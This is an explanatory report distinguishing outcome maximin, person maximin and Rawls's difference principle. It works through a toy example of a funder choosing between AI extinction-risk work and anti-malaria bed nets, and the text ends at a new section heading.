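# Helping the worst off: outcome maximin and the difference principle applied to AI extinction risk and global poverty

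## The two rules and the choice between AI safety and aid

Maximin, short for "maximise the minimum", is a family of rules for ranking options by the lowest value each contains. Two of these rules bear on how to help the worst off. Outcome maximin, from decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Person maximin, from the theory of distributive justice, selects the option under which the worst-off individual does best. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) made both ideas famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the same book he proposed the difference principle, which requires a society to arrange its social and economic inequalities to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Many writers treat that principle and person maximin as the same thing, and all three are easy to confuse because they are all described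 in terms of minimums.

The difference matters when a funder with a fixed sum has to choose between AI safety (research and policy intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm) and aid to people in extreme poverty. Human extinction is presumably close to the worst possible outcome, so outcome maximin seems to favour AI safety. Person maximin seems to favour aid, because the worst-off people alive are presumably among the global poor.

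From here on, "AI catastrophe" means an event in which advanced AI kills everyone alive. Much of the literature uses the wider term "existential catastrophe". Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* explains that this term also covers some futures with survivors, such as a permanent global totalitarian regime.

People in extreme poverty cannot reliably afford enough food, shelter and basic health care. Children born into it die young far more often than other children. Many of them die of malaria, a parasitic disease that mosquitoes spread. Insecticide-treated bed nets help prevent it.

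Philosophers and charity researchers already disagree about this choice. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists machine intelligence among the likely sources of existential risk. He calculates that cutting the total risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. He assumes that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives and multiplies that number by the change in probability. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* argues that contractualism, the moral theory that people should act on principles nobody affected could reasonably reject, supports helping the global poor more strongly than funding work against existential risk. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets.) The paper does not claim that poverty charities are better than every alternative.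 Neither argument relies on a maximin rule.

### States, outcomes and positions

Decision theorists represent a choice as a grid. Each row is an option open to the chooser. Each column is a state, which Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes as a set of conditions outside the chooser's control that matter for what to do. Each cell contains the outcome of taking that row's option in that column's state. In Thoma's example, a person is deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat, and the two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it is not.

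For the funder, the two states are that advanced AI is benign and that it is dangerous, meaning that it would kill everyone if nobody did anything to prevent it. The funder cannot change whether AI is dangerous in this sense, but the money may affect whether AI actually kills people.

A person's position is how well their life goes as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives each individual *i* in each outcome *x* a number for lifetime well-being, *w*ᵢ(*x*), and assumes that these numbers allow comparisons between people. In the example below, the number is a count of good years, so someone who lives eighty good years has a position of 80, and a child who dies at five has a position of at most 5.

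A rule about the worst-off person compares how well off people end up, which is easy to confuse with how much they lose. If a rich woman who would have lived to eighty dies at forty, she loses forty years. If a poor child who would have lived to forty dies at five, the child loses thirty-five. The woman loses more, but the child is still worse off, because the child lived only five years and the woman lived forty.

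If the funder chooses option *a* and the state is *s*, then *w*ᵢ(*a*, *s*) is the position of person *i* and *V*(*a*, *s*) is the value of the whole outcome. The simplest choice for *V* is the utilitarian one, the sum of everybody's positions.

### The rules stated exactly

To apply outcome maximin, the funder finds the state in which each option turns out worst, and then takes the option whose worst result is highest:

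choose *a* to maximise minₛ *V*(*a*, *s*).

Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, states the rule in almost these terms and traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald. The rule does not take probabilities into account, as Thoma's boat example illustrates. She gives the year afloat a utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for the chooser) of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying at home a utility of 100 either way. With even odds, the boat has an expected utility of 110, so a person who weights outcomes by probability sets sail. A person who follows outcome maximin compares only the worst outcomes, 20 and 100, and stays at home, even if the chance of an unseaworthy boat is one in a million.

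Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, used an everyday case to argue that choosing by the worst possible outcome is absurd. A New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and a fascinating, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight. Since dying in a plane crash is worse than having a dull job, a person who follows the rule turns Chicago down, however unlikely a crash is. A fair amount of the later argument about extinction risk depends on whether an AI catastrophe is enough like the plane crash for the objection to apply.

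Person maximin ranks outcomes by their lowest position. Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, gives the usual definition: one outcome is more just than another if the worst-off individual in it is better off than the worst-off individual in the other. Within a given state, then:

choose *a* to maximise minᵢ *w*ᵢ(*a*, *s*).

The two rules are easy to confuse because their formulas have the same form. Outcome maximin takes the minimum over states of the world, while person maximin takes it over people. The worst-off person may differ between options, so under person maximin the funder compares whoever is worst off under one option with whoever is worst off under the other.

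Economists often write person maximin as a measure of social welfare. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare*, reads Rawls this way, so that a society's welfare equals the lowest welfare of any member. Manski adds that this measure does not depend on how welfare is distributed above the minimum. Three people with 80, 50 and 5 good years therefore score the same as three people with 5 years each.

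Leximin repairs this by applying person maximin and breaking ties with the second-worst position, then the third-worst, and so on. In symbols, *w*₍ₖ₎(*x*) is the *k*-th number when the positions in outcome *x* are listed from lowest to highest. Outcome *x* is better than outcome *y* if *w*₍ₖ₎(*x*) is greater than *w*₍ₖ₎(*y*) at the first *k* where the two lists differ. For example, (80, 50, 5) is better than (80, 30, 5) because the lowest positions tie at 5 and the next-lowest is 50 in the first outcome and 30 in the second. Leximin and person maximin always agree when the lowest positions differ.

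### Nets or safety for Ada, Ben and Cleo

Suppose the world contains three people. Ada is rich, Ben is a poor adult, and Cleo is a poor child at risk of malaria. The funder can spend a grant on either bed nets or AI safety, but not both. Each cell below gives the number of good years in the whole lives of Ada, Ben and Cleo, in that order.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Buy nets | (80, 50, 40) | (40, 30, 6) |
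| Fund AI safety | (80, 50, 5) | (80, 50, 5) |

The numbers make sense if, for example, Ada is now 38, Ben 28 and Cleo 4, and every year so far counts as a good one. Without a net, Cleo dies of malaria at five. With a net, she survives malaria and, if AI is benign, has forty good years. If AI is dangerous and the grant went to nets, the AI catastrophe comes in two years and kills all three, at 40, 30 and 6. If the grant went to safety, there is no catastrophe, Ada and Ben live out their lives, and Cleo still dies at five because she has no net. The bottom row is the same in both states because, by assumption, the safety work succeeds whenever it is needed.

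The two rules draw on different summaries of these cells.

| | Total years, AI benign | Total years, AI dangerous | Lowest position, AI benign | Lowest position, AI dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nets | 170 | 76 | 40 | 6 |
| Fund AI safety | 135 | 135 | 5 | 5 |

If outcomes are valued by total years, a funder following outcome maximin pays for safety, because the worst outcome with safety is 135 years. The worst outcome with nets is 76 years, which happens if AI is dangerous.

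Under person maximin, the funder compares the lowest positions, which are Cleo's in every cell. If AI is benign, she has 40 years with nets and 5 with safety. If AI is dangerous, she has 6 with nets and 5 with safety. The funder therefore buys nets, without needing to know which state is true or how likely either is, because Cleo has more years with nets in both. Leximin gives the same answer, since the lowest positions never tie.

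The rules disagree only because of the right-hand column, where AI is dangerous. If the funder knew that AI was benign, nets would be the better choice under both rules, because Cleo would gain 35 years and nobody would lose any. When AI is dangerous, buying nets instead of safety means that Ada loses 40 years and Ben loses 20, while Cleo gains one. Person maximin favours nets even then. Some readers may find this hard to accept, but under this rule no loss to people who are better off, however large, can outweigh a gain to the worst-off person, as long as that person remains the worst off.

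The result for outcome maximin also depends on how the funder measures how bad an outcome is, which the rule does not specify. One way is to add up years. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, use another. In the version that the Stanford entry sets out, they pass each person's position through a function that rises more and more slowly, then add up the results. With the square root as that function, the worst outcome scores about 14.3 with nets and 18.3 with safety, so the funder still pays for safety. With a function that bends much more sharply, minus one divided by the number of years, the scores are −0.225 with nets and −0.2325 with safety, so the funder buys nets.

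Gustafsson calls the extreme case the Strict Maximin Difference Principle. The value of each outcome is the lowest position in it, and the value of each option is the value of its worst outcome. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, nets have a value of 6 and safety has a value of 5, so the principle favors nets. Choosing by the worst outcome therefore does not favor AI safety on its own. It does in this example when outcomes are valued in a way that lets the years Ada and Ben lose outweigh the one Cleo gains. Total years is the simplest such measure, and this report uses it for outcome maximin from here on unless another is named.

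The example rests on two simplifying assumptions that will have to be dropped. The first is that safety work always succeeds. Real safety work might fail, so extinction remains a possible result of funding it. The second is that the funder can reach the worst-off person. If someone even worse off than Cleo lived where nets could not reach them, the lowest position would be the same whichever way the money went, and person maximin would give no reason to prefer nets. The example also leaves out the unborn, since the same three people exist in every cell.

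One of the two remaining questions is which rule Rawls meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* observes that the maximin rule of choice and the difference principle both involve maximising a minimum, so it seems natural to assume that the rule leads directly to the principle. Barrett adds that the difference principle is narrower than person maximin. If Rawls held neither rule in the form given above, citing him supports either side of the choice less than people tend to suppose.

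The other question is whether the disagreement remains once the poor are counted among the dead. An AI catastrophe would kill Cleo as well as Ada, and the table already includes her death, which shortens her life from 40 years to 6. Nets are still better for her in the dangerous state, but only because malaria would otherwise kill her at five, a year before the catastrophe, and that extra year is the whole case for nets in that state.

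## Which rule Rawls meant

Rawls used the maximin rule of choice and his principle for the worst-off members of society for different purposes, but he sometimes called them by the same name. This helps explain why people on either side of a choice like the one between bed nets and AI safety can cite him.

### The difference principle and its name

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) introduces the difference principle by comparing two social classes. People who start out in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than those who start out among unskilled labourers, and Rawls supposes that this would remain true even after a society removed its present injustices. The difference principle permits the gap only if narrowing it would make the labourers worse off. That could happen if the prospect of high earnings leads entrepreneurs to innovate and run firms more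 efficiently, and the labourers share in the gains. Rawls says that anyone who defends the inequality must show something of this kind, but he does not claim that it actually happens.

He compares classes by means of representative persons. A representative person stands for everybody in a given social position, and Rawls judges the position by that person's expectations, meaning the primary goods that someone there can look forward to. Primary goods are things that people want whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Write *b* for a way of organising a society's institutions, *j* for a social class, and *E*(*b*, *j*) for the expectations of that class's representative person. The principle then tells a society to

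choose *b* to maximise minⱼ *E*(*b*, *j*),

provided that *b* already secures equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

Person maximin has the same form, but it takes the minimum over individuals and measures how well their whole lives go. If a labourer's child who dies of a rare disease is the worst-off individual in the country, person maximin ranks the whole outcome by that one short life. The difference principle counts the death only to the extent that it shows what labourers' children in general can expect.

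Rawls also grades societies in a way that person maximin does not allow. A scheme is perfectly just when no change in the expectations of the better off could improve those of the worst off. If further gains to the better off could still raise the worst off, the scheme is "just throughout", though not the best available. If the worst off would gain from lowering the expectations of the better off, the scheme is unjust, and Rawls regards this as the more serious fault. Someone who compares societies only by their lowest positions cannot draw this distinction, because two societies with the same minimum tie.

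Rawls also has a version of leximin, which he calls the lexical difference principle and which compares representative persons instead of individuals. He needs it for cases in which a change benefits the better off without affecting the worst off. He then sets it aside because he thinks that whenever the better off could gain a lot, there will be some way to share part of the gain with those who are worse off.

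At the end of section 13, Rawls writes that economists may want to call the difference principle the maximin criterion, but he declines to. "Maximin" is already the name of a rule for choice under great uncertainty, and he does not want to use one name for two things "that are so distinct". He also worries that the name would lead readers to think his main argument assumes extreme risk aversion, when many of his arguments do not involve risk aversion.

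### The maximin rule inside the original position

The rule of choice appears in section 26, where Rawls argues for his principles using the original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose the principles that will govern their society without knowing who they will be in it. What he calls a veil of ignorance hides their class, talents and aims in life. They choose from a short list, on which Rawls's candidate has three parts in strict order of priority: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle. He counts the last two as a single principle, so he calls the package the two principles of justice. The main rival is average utility, under which a society arranges its institutions to maximize satisfaction per person.

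Rawls observes that people would choose his two principles if they knew that an enemy was going to assign them their place in society. They would then compare societies only by the worst place in each, as outcome maximin recommends. The people in the original position do not believe in such an enemy, and Rawls calls the comparison a "heuristic device". Still, the comparison shows that Rawls must prove their situation is one of the unusual ones in which the rule makes sense.

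He illustrates the rule with three decisions whose pay-offs, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances outside the chooser's control.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

A person following maximin takes decision 3, which pays at least $500, while the other two decisions could lose $700 or $800. But suppose the chooser knows that circumstance 3 has a probability of 80% and the other two have 10% each. Decision 2 then has an expected gain of $1,110 and decision 3 only $750. Someone who had reliable odds and could bear to lose $800 would give up $360 in expected gain for the safety of decision 3.

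Rawls accepts this. He writes that the maximin rule is clearly not a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty in general. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he gives three conditions that make it plausible:

- The chooser has reason to discount estimates of probability sharply, for example because knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible or at best extremely insecure.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about what could be gained above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
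- The options that the rule rejects have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

The rule applies most clearly when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. The next section discusses whether a choice about AI extinction comes close to that.

Rawls argues that the original position comes close to meeting the conditions under which maximin is a reasonable rule. The veil of ignorance removes all knowledge of likelihoods, and the people behind it cannot even list the possible circumstances. His two principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, above all by securing their basic liberties, and he thinks they would not risk those liberties for more money. The principle of average utility might in some conditions justify serious infringements of liberty, perhaps even serfdom or slavery, if other people gained enough. Rawls thinks it would be unwise to take that chance when an acceptable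 alternative is available.

Harsanyi's traveller, who turns down a good job in Chicago for fear of a plane crash, is not a counterexample to Rawls's claim, because the case fails two of Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The traveller can find out how often planes crash and cares a good deal about having the better job. Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about the original position. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi holds that people there would maximise expected utility, and that a satisfactory utilitarian morality follows if they do.

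Even in section 26, maximin is a way of reasoning about which principles to adopt, and the difference principle is one part of what people adopt. A reader could still conclude that the difference principle depends on the maximin rule. Rawls (1974) tried to prevent this in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. He was writing for economists, who had taken up his criterion in work on optimal income taxation, and told them that the criterion of fairness and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He promised reasons for the criterion that were completely independent of the rule.

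### Where the maximin argument stops

The two principles are easy to defend against average utility, because average utility puts liberty at risk. A fairer test of the difference principle holds liberty fixed. In the preface to the revised edition, dated 1990, Rawls writes that he should have presented his argument as two comparisons. In the first, people choose between the two principles together and average utility alone. In the second, they choose between the two principles and a version in which average utility replaces only the difference principle. He thought the case for the basic liberties was much stronger at first glance than the case for the difference principle, which he concedes is "less evident" and will probably never have the same force.

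Rawls carried out this plan in his last full account of the theory, *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). He strengthens the rival by adding a social minimum, a floor below which nobody's income may fall. The result, which he calls the principle of restricted utility, keeps the liberties and opportunities, guarantees the floor, and then maximises average utility.

Suppose a society has two groups of equal size, a social minimum of $20,000 a year, and three tax systems to choose from. The first system equalises everyone's income, and output is low because nobody earns more by training or working harder.

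| Tax system | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chosen by the difference principle | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Chosen by restricted utility | 25 | 80 | 52.5 |

People who follow maximin behind the veil still prefer 30 to 25, but they no longer have a good reason to follow it. Anyone who agrees to restricted utility and then turns out to be among the less advantaged has 25 instead of 30, but still has all the basic liberties, fair opportunities and an income above the floor. Few people would call that an outcome one could hardly accept, so the condition about intolerable outcomes fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that condition implies that only one alternative is acceptable, and here there are two.

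Rawls himself writes in the *Restatement* that the reasoning for the difference principle does not rely on the maximin rule, and that the resemblance between the two is misleading. He says it is a mistake to believe that the principle depends on extreme aversion to uncertainty, and he partly blames his own exposition in *A Theory of Justice* for that mistake.

This weakens a familiar way of defending priority for the worst off, which is to ask what people would want if they might turn out to be anyone. Rawls thought this question gives a nearly conclusive argument for equal liberty, but he needed a different argument for the difference principle.

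### The reciprocity argument

Rawls relied on an idea of reciprocity. People who regard one another as free and equal begin from equal shares, because none of them has a claim to more than the others. They have no reason to insist on equality if an unequal system would leave everyone with more, so in the example they move from 10 each to 30 for the less advantaged and 50 for the more advantaged. Beyond that point the groups' interests conflict, because the more advantaged can go from 50 to 80 only if the less advantaged fall from 30 to 25. Rawls describes the difference principle as an agreement to stop before this conflict begins.

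Rawls bases this on the view that nobody deserves to be born with marketable talents or into a comfortable family, and that much of what happens afterwards is luck too. He would let these differences remain, but wants a society's institutions to let people profit from them only in ways that benefit everyone, including the people with the least. The more talented would still earn more, by using their talents in ways that raise the incomes of the less talented.

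According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls also predicts that the poorest members of a society run on restricted utility would become resentful and withdraw from public life, because they would know that policy sometimes sacrifices their interests to other people's prosperity. Although they would have enough to live on, they would feel that the society was not theirs. Citizens would also keep arguing about the size of the social minimum, since restricted utility provides no standard for setting it. These are empirical conjectures, and a restricted utilitarian who accepted them could respond by raising the minimum.

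Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that reciprocity of this kind does not single out the difference principle. Both unequal systems in the example are better for both groups than equal division, so everyone would gain if a society went straight from 10 each to 25 and 80. If that system then became the starting point, a move to 30 and 50 would leave the more advantaged with 30 less, and they could complain that others were gaining at their expense.

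Rawls gets a different answer because he imagines the society starting with taxes high enough to equalise incomes and lowering them a little at a time. The system that is best for the less advantaged is then the first one reached from which no further change benefits everybody. Otsuka objects that nothing justifies considering the systems in this order, so coming first has no moral significance. Equal division has a special claim to be the standard of comparison, but a society starting there can consider low taxes as readily as high ones.

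Otsuka grants Rawls one of his premises. If the same people make up the less advantaged group under every system, the system with 30 and 50 is the only efficient one in which none of the better off's income comes at the expense of the worse off. But that test already favours the less advantaged, whereas Rawls's initial notion of reciprocity, that everyone should gain compared with equality, is neutral between the groups.

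Otsuka also notes, in Rawls's favor, that the difference principle selects the only efficient system that is better for both groups than every inefficient one. Suppose a fourth system would give the less advantaged 28 and the more advantaged 40. Both groups gain from a move to 30 and 50, but the less advantaged lose from a move to 25 and 80. Otsuka nevertheless holds that the natural way to repair Rawls's argument leads to restricted utility. He then defends the difference principle by appealing to a more personal kind of reciprocity, which depends on whether particular individuals are worse off than they could have been.

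The objection looks correct. Rawls could answer that the less advantaged have the stronger complaint at 25 because they have the least and could have had more. Many people will find that persuasive, but it appeals directly to the priority of the worst off, which the argument from reciprocity was supposed to justify. So a donor who hopes to use the difference principle would be relying on a principle whose support Rawls thought fairly delicate, and whose main argument is open to serious challenge even in the case it was designed for.

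### Why readers still merge the two

People confuse the two rules partly because both maximise a minimum. Section 26 adds to the confusion because Rawls calls his principles the maximin solution to the problem of social justice and only afterwards explains how limited the comparison is. A reader who stops before that explanation will take the difference principle to be what a very cautious person would choose.

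Economists then made "maximin" the usual word for the principle. They needed a measure of social welfare for models of taxation, and the welfare of the worst-off person or group is an easy one to write down. These models leave out the liberties, the opportunities and often the representative persons. Manski's formula is a recent example.

Rawls himself called the difference principle a maximin principle for a time. The title of his 1974 article uses the name that the revised *Theory of Justice* rejects, and Shenoy and Martin, in a formal study of the difference principle, list places in his writings of 1974 and 1978 where he explicitly calls it a maximin principle. By the *Restatement* he had returned to "difference principle", explaining that he kept the term to distinguish the principle from the maximin rule of choice.

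Bostrom did separate the two meanings in his work on existential risk. He rejects outcome maximin, which he calls "maximin", as a guide to reducing the risk of extinction. In footnote 11, he notes that welfare economists, following Rawls, use the word for a different principle, that given certain constraints, people ought to choose the state that maximises the expectation of the worst-off classes. He adds that his criticism does not necessarily affect this version.

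The footnote is more accurate than much of what people write about Rawls, because it includes the constraints, the expectations and the classes in Rawls's principle. But if Bostrom's objection to maximin applies only to the rule about outcomes, the argument about priorities still needs a separate answer for someone who cares about the worst-off people, and the footnote doesn't give one.

### What the difference principle governs

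The difference principle applies to what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, the public system of rules under which people work together and acquire claims to a share of what they produce. These rules include the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. The principle comes last in Rawls's order of priority, so a government may not restrict the basic liberties or close careers to some citizens in order to raise the incomes of the poorest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Rawls assigns the principle to the stage at which legislators, who know the relevant facts about their own society, decide how to organise the economy and property. He did not want it in the constitution, where judges could use it to overrule legislators. Rawls also confined the principle to a single society and left justice between peoples to a separate theory.

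A funder with a grant to give away faces a problem much closer to what Rawls calls allocative justice, which he discusses in section 14 and treats as a different subject from the one his two principles address. Allocative justice arises when someone has a given collection of goods to divide among definite individuals with known desires and needs, who did not produce the goods and do not cooperate with one another. In such a case, he writes, it is natural to share the goods according to need, or even to maximise total satisfaction. He denies that distributive justice in a society is a problem of this kind. His two principles cannot be used to judge, in the abstract, which of two distributions of a given stock among particular people is better.

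Ada, Ben and Cleo are definite individuals with known needs, and they did not produce the grant. A defender of the extension might reply that rich and poor people do cooperate through trade, and that the donor's money came from a system in which both took part. That may be a good argument for reforming the system, but it does not obviously make the choice of a single gift a choice of institutions.

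The limits also matter for the hardest feature of the example. When AI is dangerous, person maximin still favours buying nets, even though Cleo gains only one year and Ada and Ben lose sixty between them. Rawls considered an objection of this form. It seems extraordinary, he writes, that the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars should depend on whether the prospects of the worst off rise or fall by a penny. He compares this to a known difficulty with the maximin rule of choice. Suppose one option pays either nothing or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. For every *n*, a person who follows the rule takes the second option, since 1/*n* is more than nothing. When *n* is a thousand, they give up the chance of a thousand to be sure of at least a thousandth.

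Rawls replies that the difference principle was never meant for such cases. It works together with his other principles, and in a society with equal liberties, wide access to education and competitive markets, he expects that the better off will rarely gain much without others benefiting too. He therefore thinks the choice between a billion and a penny will not come up. He repeats that social justice is not a matter of allocating amounts of something at will among given individuals.

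Whether or not the reply works for tax policy, it doesn't help a donor. The donor is dividing money among particular people, and no institutions ensure that small gains to some won't come with large losses to others. Someone who applies person maximin to the grant has to accept the result about Cleo's extra year or find another reason to reject it.

In the 1990 preface, Rawls writes that a society must assist those who lose out through accident or bad luck. But he distinguishes this assistance from the aim of what he calls a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and education widely from the start so that all citizens can manage their own affairs and cooperate as equals. He writes that the full force of the difference principle appears in a property-owning democracy or a liberal socialist system, not in a welfare state. Paying for a child's bed net looks more like assistance than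 like a reform of the terms of cooperation, and many reasons for giving assistance have nothing to do with maximising a minimum.

Rawls meant neither outcome maximin nor person maximin as a guide for donors. He used outcome maximin to reason about one very unusual choice, and he denied that it was a sound rule in general. A funder who cites him in support of AI safety has to show that the conditions he attached to the rule hold in a real decision, made by people who know who they are. Person maximin is closer to what he believed because, like the difference principle, it does not allow gains to people who are better off to make up for a lower minimum. But calling it Rawlsian extends his view, and a defence of that extension would have to explain why a principle about the expectations of social classes should apply to the whole lives of individuals, and why it should bind a donor who acts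 without the institutions that Rawls counted on to keep its demands reasonable.

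## Applying outcome maximin to AI extinction

The case for AI safety under outcome maximin depends on the assumption that extinction can no longer happen once the funder has paid for safety work. This assumption is almost certainly false.

### The procedure

A funder who wants to apply the rule goes through five steps:

1. List the options, here buying nets and funding AI safety.
2. List the states, here whether AI is benign or dangerous.
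3. Value the outcome of each option in each state, here by adding up everyone's good years.
4. Find the lowest value that each option has in any state.
5. Choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that the values only have to rank the outcomes from worst to best, so the funder does not need to know how much worse one outcome is than another. No step uses probabilities. The list of states therefore matters a great deal, because adding even a very unlikely state can change an option's lowest value.

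Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo may also face a kind of dangerous AI that the funder's grant cannot fix. In that case, the catastrophe comes in two years whatever the funder does. The totals are now as follows.

| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous, safety work would succeed | AI is dangerous, safety work would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nets | 170 | 76 | 76 |
| Fund AI safety | 135 | 135 | 75 |

In the last column, Ada dies at 40 and Ben at 30 under both options. Cleo dies at six if she has a net, and malaria kills her at five if the money goes to safety. The three therefore live a total of 76 years in the worst outcome with nets and 75 in the worst outcome with safety, so a funder following outcome maximin buys nets. Person maximin already favoured nets, and the two rules now agree.

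One year of Cleo's life decides the choice, even though safety work would save 59 more years than nets in the middle column. The new state only adds the possibility that safety work fails. AI is still as dangerous as before, and safety work is still as valuable where it succeeds.

Failed safety work could still count under the rule if it delayed the catastrophe. If Ada and Ben each lived an extra year, the total for safety would rise to 77, and the funder would pay for safety after all. But the funder could list a state in which everybody dies tonight from a cause that no grant could affect. The three have had 70 good years in total, so the options would tie at 70, and the funder would have no reason under the rule to prefer either.

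### Why lowering a probability counts for nothing

Bostrom objects to maximin because nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero. For example, a vacuum phase transition, a change in the basic state of empty space that would destroy whatever it reached, might have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could arrive at any moment. Someone following maximin would therefore have to assume that extinction is about to happen and choose whatever does the most good in that case. Bostrom concludes that maximin implies we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow, which he finds tempting but implausible.

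The result is the same if the funder can also choose to pay for a party. Suppose the grant could fund two years of feasts, and each of those years counts as one and a half good years for anyone alive. Cleo has no net and still dies at five. If AI is dangerous, Ada ends up with 41 good years, Ben with 31 and Cleo with 5.5. The total of 77.5 is higher than the worst-case total with nets or with safety, so the funder pays for the party. If AI is benign, the three have 32.5 fewer good years in total than they would have had with nets. Some possible fates may also be worse than extinction, in which case a funder following the rule would focus on those instead.

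Let *q* be the probability of an AI catastrophe if the funder buys nets, and *d* the amount by which funding safety would lower it, so that the probability with safety funding is *q* − *d*. Under outcome maximin, the choice depends only on whether *q* − *d* is zero, not on how likely the catastrophe is otherwise. Reducing the risk from 50% to one in a million therefore makes no difference, but eliminating a one-in-a-million risk can reverse the choice.

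Harsanyi objected to this discontinuity in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He thought it extremely irrational to let a possible misfortune determine what one does, no matter how unlikely it is. He wrote that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

In Harsanyi's example, a traveller refuses a good job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Harsanyi assumes that someone who stays in New York has no chance of dying in the near future. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, since a New Yorker could be run over on the way to work. The traveller would then have to compare dying with a dull job in New York to dying with an interesting one in Chicago, and maximin would no longer support staying at home. People who use maximin to argue for AI safety make the same assumption about the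 option they prefer.

Bostrom's own rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Funding safety raises that probability by *d*, so maxipok supports it whenever *d* is above zero and nets do not reduce the risk as much. Maxipok therefore provides an argument for prioritising extinction risk, but the argument depends on probability, which outcome maximin leaves out.

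### Ignoring far-fetched states

One way to repair the rule is to exclude fanciful disasters from the list of states. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, which allows people to choose by the worst case only if Rawls's three conditions hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a further condition, that the outcomes be "realistic" and the threats credible. Gardiner (2010) explains in *Ethics and climate change* why precaution needs such limits. Critics complain that without them, people could invoke it to stop any activity, however beneficial, because of any worry, however fanciful.

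A plausibility threshold excludes the vacuum transition. It also allows Harsanyi's traveller to accept the job in Chicago if the chance of a crash is below the threshold. It helps the case for AI safety much less. In the table, the state in which safety work would succeed has probability *d*, and the state in which it would fail has probability *q* − *d*. Suppose the risk is 10% and a grant lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point. Success then has a probability of 0.01% and failure 9.99%. If the funder ignores every state with a probability below 1%, they ignore the one in which safety work saves everyone, and nets are better in both remaining states.

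A threshold favours safety only if the probability of success is above it and the probability of failure is below it. This requires the grant to remove more than half of the total risk.

A defender could instead apply the threshold to each option separately, asking whether a catastrophe is plausible if the funder chooses it. If the risk is just over 1% with nets and just under 1% with safety, the funder counts the catastrophe only against nets and pays for safety. But a grant that reduces the risk by the same amount from 10% still makes no difference to the comparison. If the risk is already below 1%, the funder ignores extinction. This moves the discontinuity that Harsanyi complained about from zero to 1%, and the defender has to justify the new threshold.

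Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, also notes that Gardiner's principle is for people who lack reliable probabilities, but anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic has some idea of its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible answer from the philosopher David Resnik, who judges whether a threat is plausible by the scientific arguments for it, such as those from coherence, analogy and precedent, without setting a minimum probability. By that standard too, the failure of a safety project seems at least as credible as its success.

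In *Maximin*, the Harvard legal scholar Sunstein (2020) calls maximin in general "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes a partial exception for Knightian uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but cannot assign probabilities to it. Even then, he argues, they should consider how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it.

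Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, and another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst outcome of −6. Someone following maximin chooses the first. Sunstein thinks this choice makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10. By this test, a difference between 76 and 75 total years is a weak reason to buy nets. Sunstein's approach therefore greatly weakens the maximin argument for nets, but it does not provide a maximin argument for safety.

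A related rule, minimax regret, does favour safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it alongside maximin. An option's regret in a given state is how far its outcome falls short of the best the chooser could have achieved in that state, and the chooser takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is 59 years for nets, in the state where safety work would have succeeded, and 35 years for safety, in the state where AI is benign. The economists Chisholm and Clarke recommend this rule for precaution partly because it can support measures that may not work.

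However, the size of *d* has no effect on regret either, so a grant with one chance in a billion of preventing the catastrophe receives the same support as one with an even chance. Harsanyi's traveller would still turn down the good job in Chicago, assuming that dying instead of keeping the dull job is a bigger loss than keeping the dull job instead of having the good one.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

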